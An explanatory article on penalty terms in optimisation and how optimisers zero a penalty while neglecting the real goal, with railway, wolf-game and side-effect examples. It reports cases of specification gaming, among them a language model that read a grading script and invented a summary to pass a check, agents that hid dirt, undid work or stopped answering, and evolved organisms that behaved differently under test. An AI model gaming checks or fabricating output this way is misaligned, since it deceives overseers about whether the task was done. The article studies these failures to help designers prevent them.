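# Penalty terms driven to zero at the expense of the true goal: how it happens, how to detect it and what to do about it

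## Objectives with penalty terms, and the failure defined

Much of engineering and nearly all of machine learning works by optimisation, in which a designer writes down a numerical objective and a program searches for the settings that give it the best value. Designers often want one thing while avoiding another, such as a network that classifies images accurately without using too much memory, or a chatbot that answers questions without producing dangerous text. A common way to express this is to add a penalty term to a primary term. The primary term represents what the designer wants, and the penalty term grows with the unwanted thing and equals zero when it is absent.

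This arrangement fails if the optimiser brings the penalty to zero but leaves the intended task largely undone, even though the combined score looks good.

### The total and its parts

In symbols, the optimiser works on

total(x) = f(x) + c · g(x)

Here x is whatever the optimiser can change, such as the numerical parameters of a neural network. The primary term is f, and lower values are better. The penalty g is multiplied by c, its coefficient or weight, which is a fixed number, zero or larger. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, call this form fixed weighted-sum penalization and attribute its popularity to convenience, since it gives standard training software a single quantity to minimise. Some objectives use rewards, where higher is better, and a reward for compliance is then a penalty with the sign reversed.

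Take a railway dispatcher with 100 trains on the day's timetable. Let x be the plan for the day, f the number of trains cancelled and g the number that arrive late. The coefficient works as an exchange rate: at c = 4, one late arrival costs as much as four cancellations. Suppose that the dispatcher has three plans, with these invented figures:

| Plan | f (cancelled) | g (late) | Total at c = 0.2 | Total at c = 1 | Total at c = 2 | Total at c = 4 |
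|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run everything | 0 | 40 | 8 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Cancel 8 trains and use their crews and track slots to keep the rest moving | 8 | 10 | 10 | 18 | 28 | 48 |
| Cancel all 40 trains that would be late | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

At c = 0.2, the plan that minimizes the objective runs every train. At c = 1 or c = 2 it cancels eight trains, and at c = 4 it cancels forty.

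*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes an optimiser as any procedure that produces a series of candidates and tends to move towards those with a better total, even if it never reaches the best one. Gradient descent, the usual method for neural networks, works out which small change in the parameters would lower the total fastest, makes that change, and repeats. The direction of each step comes from the slope of f plus c times the slope of g, and this sum doesn't show which term supplied the improvement.

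In the table, at c = 1, running every train and cancelling forty both total 40, so the total gives an optimiser no reason to choose one over the other, even though passengers would have a preference. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) describes the weighted sum as "fully compensatory", meaning that a loss on one criterion is acceptable whenever a gain on another outweighs it in the sum.

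Germany's state railway, Deutsche Bahn, has been accused of something close to the forty-cancellation plan. The German weekly Der Spiegel reported that the railway's managers had approved cancelling long-distance trains to raise punctuality ratings, because the statistics leave cancelled trains out. NPR's *Germany's train service is one of Europe's worst* (2025) relays the allegation and the company's denial that it embellishes its data. Logan's *DB accused of cancelling delayed trains to improve punctuality stats* reports that staff told the magazine two cancelled trains ran on to their destinations empty. The company replied that cancelling them made sense because passengers had other connections. Whether or not the allegation is true, leaving cancelled trains out of punctuality figures is ordinary practice. Kompetenzcenter Integraler Taktfahrplan NRW, which publishes quality figures for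 regional trains in North Rhine-Westphalia, says cancellations don't affect its punctuality figure because it records them separately.

### What counts as the failure

To judge whether the dispatcher has failed, we also need a limit, ε, in the same units as the penalised quantity g(x), which g(x) must not exceed. We write f* for the lowest value of f among all solutions with g(x) ≤ ε. The failure has occurred when the optimiser returns a solution with g at or near zero and f much worse than f*.

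Suppose the railway tolerates ten late trains a day and has to cancel at least eight trains to meet that limit, so f* is 8. A plan with forty cancellations is then worse than necessary by 32. It over-satisfies the requirement, meaning that it does better than the limit requires at the expense of the primary term. We compare the plan with f* because meeting a requirement usually makes the primary term worse. Compared with the unrestricted timetable, which has no cancellations, the loss would be 40, but eight of those cancellations are needed to meet the limit. If the railway tolerated no late trains and had no better plan, all forty cancellations would be necessary, and any objection should be to the requirement.

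An example from Ramirez and colleagues shows that whether driving a penalty to zero counts as a failure depends on the limit it replaces. The task is to minimise cos(x) for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(x) at or below ε. The lowest attainable value of cos(x) is √(1 − ε²). If the limit is replaced by a penalty c · sin(x) with any c above 1, the minimiser is x = 0, where the penalty is zero and cos(x) is 1, its worst value on the range. With a limit of 0.1, the best attainable value is 0.995, so the penalty version loses almost nothing. With a limit of 0.8, the best attainable value is 0.6, so the same solution, x = 0, is a real failure.

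Outside textbook cases nobody knows f* exactly, and a reference solution has to stand in for it: an earlier model, a hand-written rule, a human's attempt. Any reference that meets the limit and has a lower f proves that the optimiser's result was worse than necessary, by at least the difference. Not having found one proves much less. Formal work on the neighbouring problem of faulty rewards relies on the same device. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues under which a stand-in reward is hackable if the policy that is best by that reward does worse, by the true reward, than a chosen reference policy. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions.)

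The designer has to judge both how much worse counts as "much worse" and where to set the limit, and it is easier to do this honestly before seeing the result. Some penalised quantities have no natural threshold and only need to be discouraged, and Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty may suit these better than a hard limit. Even then, the designer has to decide how low is low enough, because otherwise there is nothing to compare f with.

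### Four causes

The same pair of numbers, g at zero and f poor, can come about in more than one way, and the repairs differ.

Neglecting the goal may be the best way to satisfy the stated objective, in which case the repair has to change the objective. At c = 4, the dispatcher who cancels forty trains has calculated correctly, and a stronger search would only reach that plan sooner. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, attribute such behaviour to a misspecified task, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, likewise warn that a wrong objective leads to harmful results "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

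Alternatively, a better solution also had a better total, but the optimiser never reached it. With c = 2, the plan with forty cancellations has a total of 40. Reinstating a single late train gives 39 + 2 × 1 = 41, which is worse, so a search that changes one train at a time stops at forty cancellations. The plan with eight cancellations has a total of 28, but reaching it means rearranging many trains at once. A designer who has a good reference solution can tell a stalled search from a bad objective by comparing the reference's total with the optimiser's. If the reference's total is lower, the search stalled; if it is higher, the objective itself favours the bad result.

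Stalled searches are fairly common. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error on a numerical reward, often settles on inferior policies, and that several well-known cases of misbehaving agents were not optimal even by the faulty reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned a set of small grid-world safety tests into text tasks for language models. Training on the visible reward widened the gap between that reward and a hidden safety score. They attribute this to the models being competent from the outset and locking into locally rewarding strategies before discovering safer ones. This lock-in is a search failure only if a safer strategy would also have earned more of the visible reward; if it would have earned less, the objective is at fault.

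Sometimes a measured penalty falls to zero only because the measurement misses the remaining problem. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells, a disposal bin and a simulated robot that could either carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug. A simple sensor counted the cells that did not look dirty, so rewarding a high count amounted to penalizing visible dirt. An agent trained on the sensor's score, plus some guidance on where to move, finished with a sensor score of 23 and a true score of 0 because it had covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. A second agent, whose reward also included a penalty for covering dirt or ending a run while still carrying it, finished with the same sensor score but a true score of 2 out of a possible 4. The second agent also had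 demonstrations of honest cleaning and 300 more training episodes, so the added penalty may not explain all of the improvement. Still, the equal sensor scores show that the sensor could not distinguish cleaning from hiding dirt.

A measurement can miss a problem without any concealment. Ramirez and colleagues note that a model can meet a constraint on its training data and violate it on new data. Logan reports that a German long-distance train counts as late only if it arrives more than six minutes behind schedule, so if every train ran five minutes late, the lateness penalty would be zero.

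The remaining cause is that the true goal was never in the objective. The dispatcher's f counts cancelled trains, so a full train counts the same as an empty one. NPR's reporter travelled from Munich to Berlin on a train at double capacity, with half the passengers standing for more than four hours, because another fully booked express had dropped out at the last minute, which f would record as one cancellation. According to Amodei and colleagues, an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives the rest no weight, so a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path. Some omissions do more damage than others. Skalse and colleagues imagine a house with three equally important rooms and a robot whose reward covers only the attic. That reward ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen, although the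 owner would prefer the two rooms. If the reward also covers the bedroom, no such reversal can occur.

Some of these causes are easier for an outsider to detect than others. A bad coefficient or a stalled search worsens f, so anyone can find it by comparing f on its own with a reference. An unmeasured violation or a missing goal can leave both f and g looking good. The comparison in the definition then has to use the true goal and the true requirement, measured independently of the objective.

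### Specification gaming, reward hacking and Goodhart's law

This failure is a kind of specification gaming, which Krakovna and colleagues define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Their everyday example is a student who copies homework to get the right answers. When the objective is a reward, the usual name is reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) note in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* that some writers use "reward hacking" only for exploits during training, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, including after training.

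One of their tests resembles a penalty driven to zero. A language model had to complete a batch of tasks, but the file for one of them was empty. A loose automatic check confirmed only that every task had an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, an Anthropic model from 2025, read the grading script and then made up a summary of an article that did not exist, so no answers were missing. Every frontier model in the study gamed its specification at least some of the time in a majority of the eight settings. In four pairs of openly available models, the version trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning did so 32% to 170% more often than its predecessor.

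Some penalty failures do not fit the definition neatly. If the search stalls, for example, the result does not satisfy even the literal objective as well as it could. The cause matters more than the label when judging a result, because rewriting the objective will not help a search that could not find the good solution.

Goodhart's law is an older and broader idea than the failure of penalty terms. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, remarked in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the later, more familiar wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", and Marilyn Strathern with making it popular. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose success normally rises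 with the amount of bleach it uses. If the robot is rewarded for using bleach, it may pour bleach down the drain.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), following Manheim and Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The one that fits penalties best is extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the measure out of the range where it tracked the goal. On ordinary days, a railway with fewer late trains is probably serving its passengers better, but that relation may well no longer hold at exactly zero late trains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in the training of large models, where high scores go with real quality early on but superficial features dominate the score later. The law is only a tendency. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that optimising a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, can keep raising the goal or can drive it to its minimum,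 depending on how the error between the two is distributed.

The best-known case of specification gaming involved no penalty term. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its score averaged about 20% above that of human players. The reward for the main task measured the wrong thing, and the agent pursued it vigorously. If the boat instead had a sound reward for finishing the race and a heavy penalty for collisions, it might never leave the starting line, because staying there would avoid the penalty.

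## Before training: find the cheapest way to remove the penalty

A trivial solution makes a penalty zero by doing nothing useful, like a boat that never leaves the starting line. A chatbot that loses points for harmful text can refuse every request, and a neural network that loses points for violating a physical equation can often output zero everywhere. These solutions are simple enough that a designer can usually find them with pencil and paper and calculate their total scores in a line or two. It is best to do this before training, when changing the objective takes almost no work.

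### The check

1. For each penalty term, list the ways to make it zero or to stop it growing. The usual candidates are doing nothing, ending the run early, giving an empty or constant output, tampering with whatever the term measures, and undoing the work after collecting the reward.
2. Work out the total for each candidate, counting every penalty and not only the one it removes.
3. Work out the total for the behaviour wanted, once for a skilled agent and once for a beginner that tries and mostly fails.
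4. Compare them. If a candidate beats the skilled agent, the objective is at fault. If it beats the beginner but not the skilled agent, the search may stall.
5. After changing any number or rule, start again.

The beginner's case matters because a model is a beginner when training starts. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) describes what can happen in a common way of training language models, where the model attempts the same task several times and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all earn the same task reward, so only the penalties determine which attempts score above average. The best-scoring attempt may then be the one that did least. Li and Shi call this the inaction trap. When they trained on a penalty with no task reward, task success fell to zero in every run.

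### The wolf that hit the rock

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes a game that became famous on the Chinese internet. A simulated wolf had to catch sheep. It gained 10 points for a catch, lost 1 point and died if it ran into a rock, and lost 0.1 points for every second of delay. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found that the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep and had learned to run into the rock instead.

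The time penalty of 0.1 per second ends only when the wolf catches a sheep or crashes. A wolf that crashes after one second scores −1 − 0.1 = −1.1. A wolf that chases for T seconds and catches a sheep with probability p scores about 10p − 0.1T. The two scores are equal when p = 0.01T − 0.11.

The answer now depends on T, whose value we have to assume. If a chase lasts 30 seconds, the break-even p is 0.19, so a wolf that catches a sheep less than about one time in five scores higher by crashing. At 60 seconds, the break-even p is 0.49. At 10 seconds, chasing is always better, because even a chase with no chance of success loses only 1 point.

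With T = 30, a beginner that succeeds one time in twenty scores −2.5, and a skilled wolf that succeeds nine times in ten scores 6. Crashing scores −1.1, which is better than the beginner's score but worse than the skilled wolf's. A wolf that crashes still loses points for hitting the rock and for one second of delay, but this is the smallest loss that stops the penalties from growing. The list of candidates therefore has to include ways to stop a penalty from accumulating, even if they don't bring it to zero.

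One of the designers, Sdust, replied to critics of the reward numbers that the main problem was too little training. With more iterations, the wolf did learn to catch sheep. If the rewards stayed the same, the earlier failure was a stalled search, and the arithmetic supports that reading, at least for chases of ordinary length. The arithmetic also explains why the wolves got worse, since moving from −2.5 to −1.1 is an improvement by the only measure the training used.

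The numbers still contributed to the detour, because the beginner could have avoided it with different ones. Suppose a clumsy beginner catches a sheep in one chase in twenty and ends one chase in four by hitting a rock after the full 30 seconds.

| Rules | Crash after 1 second | Stand still for 30 seconds | Clumsy chase | Skilled chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.1 | −3 | −2.75 | 6 |
| Rock costs 3 | −3.1 | −3 | −3.25 | 6 |
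| No time penalty | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | 9 |

Increasing the penalty for hitting the rock, the obvious fix, makes crashing unattractive, but standing still still scores higher than a clumsy chase. Removing the time penalty makes the chase score highest from the start, but then the wolf has no reason to hurry.

A rule of thumb from language-model training would have missed the problem in the wolf game. *RLNVR* (2025) trained a model with several penalties, for faults such as echoing the prompt, repetition and lack of variety. Each was worth 0.1 to 0.3 points, against positive rewards of 0.1 to 0.8. The model learned to echo simple text, even though echoing was penalized, because anything more adventurous risked several penalties. *RLNVR* gives two different figures for the largest possible sum of penalties, 0.85 and 2.8, but both exceed the largest positive reward. It cut the penalties by 60–75%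 and recommends keeping their largest possible sum below half of a typical reward. The wolf game passes that test, since a 30-second chase that ends at a rock loses 4 points, less than half of the 10 for a catch. But the rule doesn't account for how seldom a beginner earns the reward.

### Language models that stop answering

A scoring rule for factual questions creates the same problem. To discourage made-up answers, a developer gives a language model 1 point for a right answer, takes away λ points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining to answer. Answering then has a higher expected score than declining only if the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of training with this rule in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*.

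One of their simulations used λ = 4.5, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above about 0.82. The simulated model had a 0.9 chance of being right on half of the questions and a 0.2 chance on the rest. It would average −1.475 points per question by answering everything, 0.225 by answering only the easy half, and 0 by never answering. As in the wolf example, the trivial solution scores better than the beginner's strategy (answering everything) and worse than the expert's (answering only the easy half). The trained model ended up answering nothing.

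Che and colleagues then trained real models on trivia questions, using a mixture hard enough that answering everything lost points. They tracked 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could answer correctly at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When they switched off the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 1.000, so the losses on hard questions had caused the model to stop answering easy ones.

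Training of this kind usually includes a term that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but it didn't prevent this collapse. If the model answers with probability σ, the pull from the reward and the pull back towards the original model are both multiplied by σ(1 − σ). Both shrink as σ approaches zero, so a model that has nearly stopped answering is barely pushed in either direction.

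More training doesn't reliably fix this problem. A model with 7 billion parameters also fell silent by step 10, stayed silent for roughly 6,000 steps, and recovered somewhere between steps 6,300 and 7,900. The smaller model had not recovered by step 8,000. Sdust's wolf got out of its trap, but a designer who finds a trivial solution before the agent does can't count on more training to get the agent out of it.

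### Side effects and the agent that does nothing

Some penalties are defined so that they are zero when the agent does nothing. A robot may break things while doing its job, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes listing every possible breakage as laborious and brittle. Researchers have therefore tried to penalise unnecessary change in general, which requires a baseline state of the world to compare the present one with.

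Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total at each step as

r − β · d(s; s′)

where r is the task reward, s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far apart they are, and β is the coefficient. Their own choice for d is relative reachability. For every possible state of the world, it takes how much harder that state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline, counts improvements as zero, and averages the results. Breaking a vase puts all states with an intact vase out of reach, so it costs more than moving the vase aside.

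The choice of baseline determines which trivial solutions exist. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent loses points for irreversible changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Agents with this baseline and a relative-reachability penalty took the sushi off the belt to avoid being penalized when the customer ate it.

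The natural alternative is an inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In another test, a vase was travelling towards the end of a belt, where it would break, and the agent earned 50 points for taking it off. In the world without the agent the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation and loses the agent points at every later step. Several agents took the vase off, collected the 50 points, and put it back on the belt, which stopped the penalty. This trivial solution outscores even a skilled agent that leaves the vase in safety, so the objective is at fault.

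Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent loses points for each effect once, when it causes the effect, so it gains nothing by undoing its work later. An agent that never acts also receives no penalty, which Turner et al. count as a merit. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* adopted the same baseline in 2025 for the same reasons.

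Free inaction puts a ceiling on the coefficient, and Turner and colleagues' method, attainable utility preservation, lets us calculate where it is. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the penalty adds up how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve each of them, compared with doing nothing:

total = R − λ · PENALTY / SCALE

R is the task reward, and SCALE is the agent's combined ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing. In most of the test environments, reaching the goal gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode. The agent can't achieve any auxiliary goal after the episode ends, so PENALTY equals SCALE and PENALTY/SCALE is exactly 1. The net reward for finishing the task is therefore 1 − λ. At λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments, this is 0.33, more than the 0 for doing nothing. With λ above 1 it is negative, and Turner and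 colleagues report that the agent never finished. Dividing by SCALE keeps this threshold at 1 whatever the auxiliary goals are. Without the division, the threshold would depend on the arbitrary size of the random auxiliary rewards.

An agent past the threshold can look well behaved. One environment tested whether the agent would disable its own off-switch, and two variants of the method left the switch alone only when λ was above 1. The agent could not reach the goal in that environment without disabling the switch, so stopping short was the right outcome. But the same λ would have kept it from reaching the goal in the other environments too, and someone who checked only for side effects would have counted every environment as a success.

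Krakovna and colleagues tested eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that did best on a performance score that the agent could not see. Designers outside a test suite have no such score, but they can still narrow the range by comparing the possible penalties with the task reward. In these tests the task reward was 50 and relative reachability runs from 0 to 1, so no single step's penalty can outweigh the task at β = 30, while at β = 300 any deviation above one sixth is enough to outweigh it. The penalty should be large enough to outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase instead of around it, but too small to outweigh the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

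A penalty for each step discourages idling, but it also encourages the agent to end the episode by the quickest means available. In the side-effects test of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent earns 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per step, and an episode can last 100 steps. An agent that spends the episode bumping into a wall scores −100, so idling would beat a route shorter than 50 steps only if the side-effect penalty exceeded 100 points. This agent can end the episode early only by reaching the goal, whereas the wolf, which also lost points for each step, could end it by running into a rock.

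Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which crashes if the driver lets go of the wheel. Measured against that baseline, spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Leike and colleagues warn more generally that if inaction has a bad outcome, an inaction baseline may lead the agent to avoid its objective or to restore the bad outcome afterwards.

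*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that work on side effects uses the inaction baseline to measure an agent's impact, not to judge its performance. It is useful for both. SafeLife, a benchmark of side-effect problems based on Conway's Game of Life, has a scoring formula that makes the comparison easy. *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments* gives it as

score = 75 · reward + 25 · (1 − length/1000) − 200 · side effects

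According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), an episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent has not completed the level. An agent that does nothing earns no reward, uses all 1,000 steps and causes no side effects, so it scores 0. A near-perfect agent scores about 100. An agent that earns the full reward in 1,000 steps scores below the idle one if its side effects exceed 75/200 = 0.375. Many trained agents finish with negative scores, which are worse than the score for doing nothing.

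The penalty doesn't have to lead to inaction, though. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before they could handle environments as large as SafeLife's. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) then applied attainable utility preservation to four SafeLife tasks, using a single random auxiliary goal, and the agents completed the tasks while avoiding many side effects.

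### Cases from the published lists

Collections of specification gaming examples are a good source of candidates for step 1. *Specification gaming examples in AI* introduced a master list that merged several earlier ones and invited submissions. In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues put the number of collected examples at about 60 in their essay on specification gaming. Most of the examples they describe involve a reward for the wrong thing, like the boat race. In a smaller group, a program avoided an error, a cost or a loss without doing its task.

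*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who develop programs by simulated evolution, includes three about GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by generating variants and keeping those that pass more tests. When MIT Lincoln Labs gave GenProg a faulty sorting program, the tests checked whether the output was in order. The repaired program always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score depended on how little a program's output differed from target files, and one program deleted the files. When the researchers limited processor use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time. These cases suggest checking before training whether a model could remove the penalty by returning empty output, deleting the data it is scored against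 or doing nothing.

A designer would have found the empty list and the sleeping program in a few minutes by checking how an empty output and an idle program score, and those checks apply to any objective. The deleted files are harder to foresee, because the designer had to notice that the program could write to the files that defined its error.

In another case, a loss disappeared without the agent learning the intended skill. The agent practised inside a simulation that another neural network had learned to generate, where it was supposed to learn to dodge fireballs shot by monsters. According to an account quoted in a comment on *Specification gaming examples in AI*, the agent instead found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, or put out fireballs as they formed.

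Repairs can also fail. ChinAI retells a story about the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. His system tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Some organisms evolved to stop copying themselves in the test environment and continue outside it. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make the test harder for the organisms to recognise. New organisms evolved to speed up their copying only some of the time, and some of them passed the test.

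An agent that is collecting a reward can look like one that is avoiding a loss. In the video game Road Runner, some agents learned to die on purpose in Level 1 instead of moving on to Level 2. *Trial without Error* (2017) explains that dying at the right moment made the agent repeat part of Level 1, where it earned more points than it could on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. A search for ways to remove a penalty would not have found this behaviour. *Trial without Error* also calls it a local optimum that a human player would never be stuck in, which makes it a stalled search like the wolf's. The master list is meant for clear hacks, not merely suboptimal solutions, so on Sdust's account the wolf may not belong there.

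### Ruling out a trivial solution by design

Once the designer knows a trivial solution, the cleanest fix is to add a condition that the right answer meets and the trivial one fails. For the sorting program, the tests could have required the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

*GenDICE* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) provides a mathematical example of how well this can work. It estimates how often a random process visits each of its states in the long run, using only a fixed set of recorded steps. PageRank, the original ranking method of Google's search engine, is an example of this problem because it measures a page's importance by the share of time that a random surfer spends on it. The data may include some pages too often and others too rarely, so the method estimates a correction ratio τ for each page, its true long-run share divided by its share in the data.

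Under the true shares, each page receives as much traffic as it holds, so a natural objective is to choose τ to minimise the imbalance between the two. Take a web with two pages. Surfers on page A always go to B, and surfers on B go to A half of the time and otherwise stay. Suppose the data contain both pages equally often. Traffic then balances whenever τ(A) is half of τ(B). The true shares are one third and two thirds, which give τ(A) = 2/3 and τ(B) = 4/3. But the values 1 and 2 also balance, and so do 0 and 0, which put no traffic on either page.

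Zhang and colleagues exclude the all-zero answer by using a fact about shares, that they add up to 1. It follows that τ, averaged over the data, must equal 1. In the example 2/3 and 4/3 average 1, whereas 1 and 2 average 1.5 and the zeros average 0. They add this normalisation condition to the objective as a penalty:

total = imbalance + (λ/2) · (average of τ − 1)²

The all-zero answer now has a total of λ/2, and the true answer still has a total of 0. Ordinarily a penalty enforces a condition exactly only as its coefficient grows without limit, which makes training unstable. Here Zhang and colleagues prove that any λ above zero gives the right answer, because the true ratio makes both terms zero at once. A designer can't expect an arbitrary coefficient to work when the terms conflict, as they did in the railway example, where fewer late trains meant more cancellations. Even in the GenDICE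 case, a tiny λ leaves the all-zero answer only slightly worse than the true one, and an imprecise optimiser might not distinguish between them.

Another way is to remove the action that makes the trivial solution possible. Che and colleagues require their model to answer every question during training and to report its confidence c. The model gets 1 − (Y − c)² for the report, where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system withholds low-confidence answers only after training. However, the new objective also has a trivial solution. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence averages 0.79, while a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence scores a perfect 1. Che and colleagues noticed this and added a reward for correct answers, which has to be worth more than 1 point to remove the incentive to answer wrongly at every level of accuracy.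 With the 2 points they used, the first model averages 1.39 and the always-wrong one still scores 1. In their runs with the smaller model, accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

Inaction often has to remain an option, because sometimes it is the right choice. An agent that phones people on a user's behalf, for example, must be able to decide not to call. Here Li and Shi recommend penalising specific forbidden actions and never a lack of progress, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. They keep the task reward as the main incentive and pair each penalty with a small credit for the permitted alternative, such as checking a precondition before acting. They also start training with a few demonstrations of compliant behaviour, because a credit can't reinforce something the agent never tries.

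Li and Shi tested a penalty for destructive commands on TerminalBench, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks by typing commands into a real computer system. Agents trained with the penalty committed 0.66 violations per episode, against 3.71 for agents trained on the task reward alone. To rule out that the agents had merely become passive, Li and Shi also counted productive actions, and found about 13 per episode with the penalty and 4 without. Task success was about 10% with the penalty and 12% without, a difference within the variation between runs. With success that low, though, any harm the penalty did to task performance would have been hard to detect.

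## Choosing between a penalty weight and a stated limit

After ruling out the trivial solutions, a designer still has to choose a coefficient for each penalty term. For some penalties, a stated limit is better than a coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues, whose position paper argues for limits, say the choice depends on whether the penalised quantity is a preference or a requirement.

A penalty term suits a preference, where the designer would accept more of the unwanted thing in return for a large enough gain elsewhere. The owner of a delivery robot, for example, may like it to move smoothly but would put up with some jerky movement for faster deliveries. A stated limit is better for a requirement, where the result is useless beyond a certain level, however good it is in other ways. For example, a model that needs more memory than a phone has will not run on that phone.

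### A coefficient sets a price

In the railway example, the plan with eight cancellations and ten late trains has the lowest total for any coefficient between about 0.27 and 3.2. A dispatcher who wants at most ten late trains can't work out that range from the limit alone, because it also depends on the other plans and changes when they do.

A smooth example shows this more exactly. Let x lie between 0 and 2, with f(x) = (x − 2)² and g(x) = x. The total, (x − 2)² + cx, is lowest at x = 2 − c/2, so the penalised quantity g is 1.5 when c = 1, 1 when c = 2, and 0.5 when c = 3. If someone multiplies f by 10, for example by changing its units, a coefficient of 2 leaves g at 1.9, whereas the instruction "keep g at or below 1" has the same effect as before.

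Ramirez and colleagues add that the effect of changing a coefficient is hard to predict, that a good value for one model may fail on another, and that a designer with several penalties must tune their coefficients together. They also object that penalties make it harder to hold developers accountable. If a classifier is supposed to treat two groups equally, a developer who lowers the coefficient on the gap between them relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. Raising a stated limit on the gap from 0 to 3% is an open change that others can dispute.

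In the smooth example, a penalty weight and a stated limit can give the same answer. Each limit between 0 and 2 has a coefficient that gives the same solution, called the limit's Lagrange multiplier. This multiplier is the rate at which the best f improves as the limit is relaxed. With a limit of 1, the best f is 1. Relaxing the limit to 1.01 lowers the best f to 0.9801, a rate of about 2 per unit, and a coefficient of 2 puts x at 1.

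Ramirez and colleagues prove that this agreement holds for convex problems in general, provided a multiplier exists. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph is never below the graph, as with a bowl or a straight slope. The designer still has to know the multiplier, which usually means solving the problem with the limit first. Training a neural network is also rarely a convex problem.

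### When no coefficient gives the right answer

Suppose the railway's middle plan were less efficient, with 25 cancellations and 20 late trains. If the limit is 20 late trains, it is still the best plan available. Its total is 25 + 20c. It beats running everything, which totals 40c, only if c is above 1.25, and it beats cancelling forty trains, which totals 40, only if c is below 0.75. No coefficient meets both conditions, so a dispatcher who relies on a coefficient will never choose this plan.

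Ramirez and colleagues make the same point with the cosine problem described earlier, where x lies between 0 and π/2 and the limit on sin(x) is 0.8. As x grows, the cosine falls and the sine rises, so the best x is the largest one the limit allows, x = 0.927, where cos(x) is 0.6.

The penalty version minimises cos(x) + c · sin(x). The second derivative of this function, −cos(x) − c · sin(x), is negative between x = 0 and x = π/2, so the function is concave and its graph bends downwards like an arch. Its lowest point is therefore always at one of the two ends, x = 0 or x = π/2, and the coefficient c only determines which.

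| c | Total at x = 0 | Total at x = 0.927 | Total at x = π/2 | Minimiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | π/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 and π/2 tie |
| 1.33 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2 | 0 |

Any coefficient below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin(x) is 1, the same result as having no limit, and any coefficient above 1 gives x = 0, the failure described earlier. The third row uses the exact Lagrange multiplier, 0.8/0.6, which doesn't help because at that coefficient the right answer has the highest, and therefore worst, total on the whole range.

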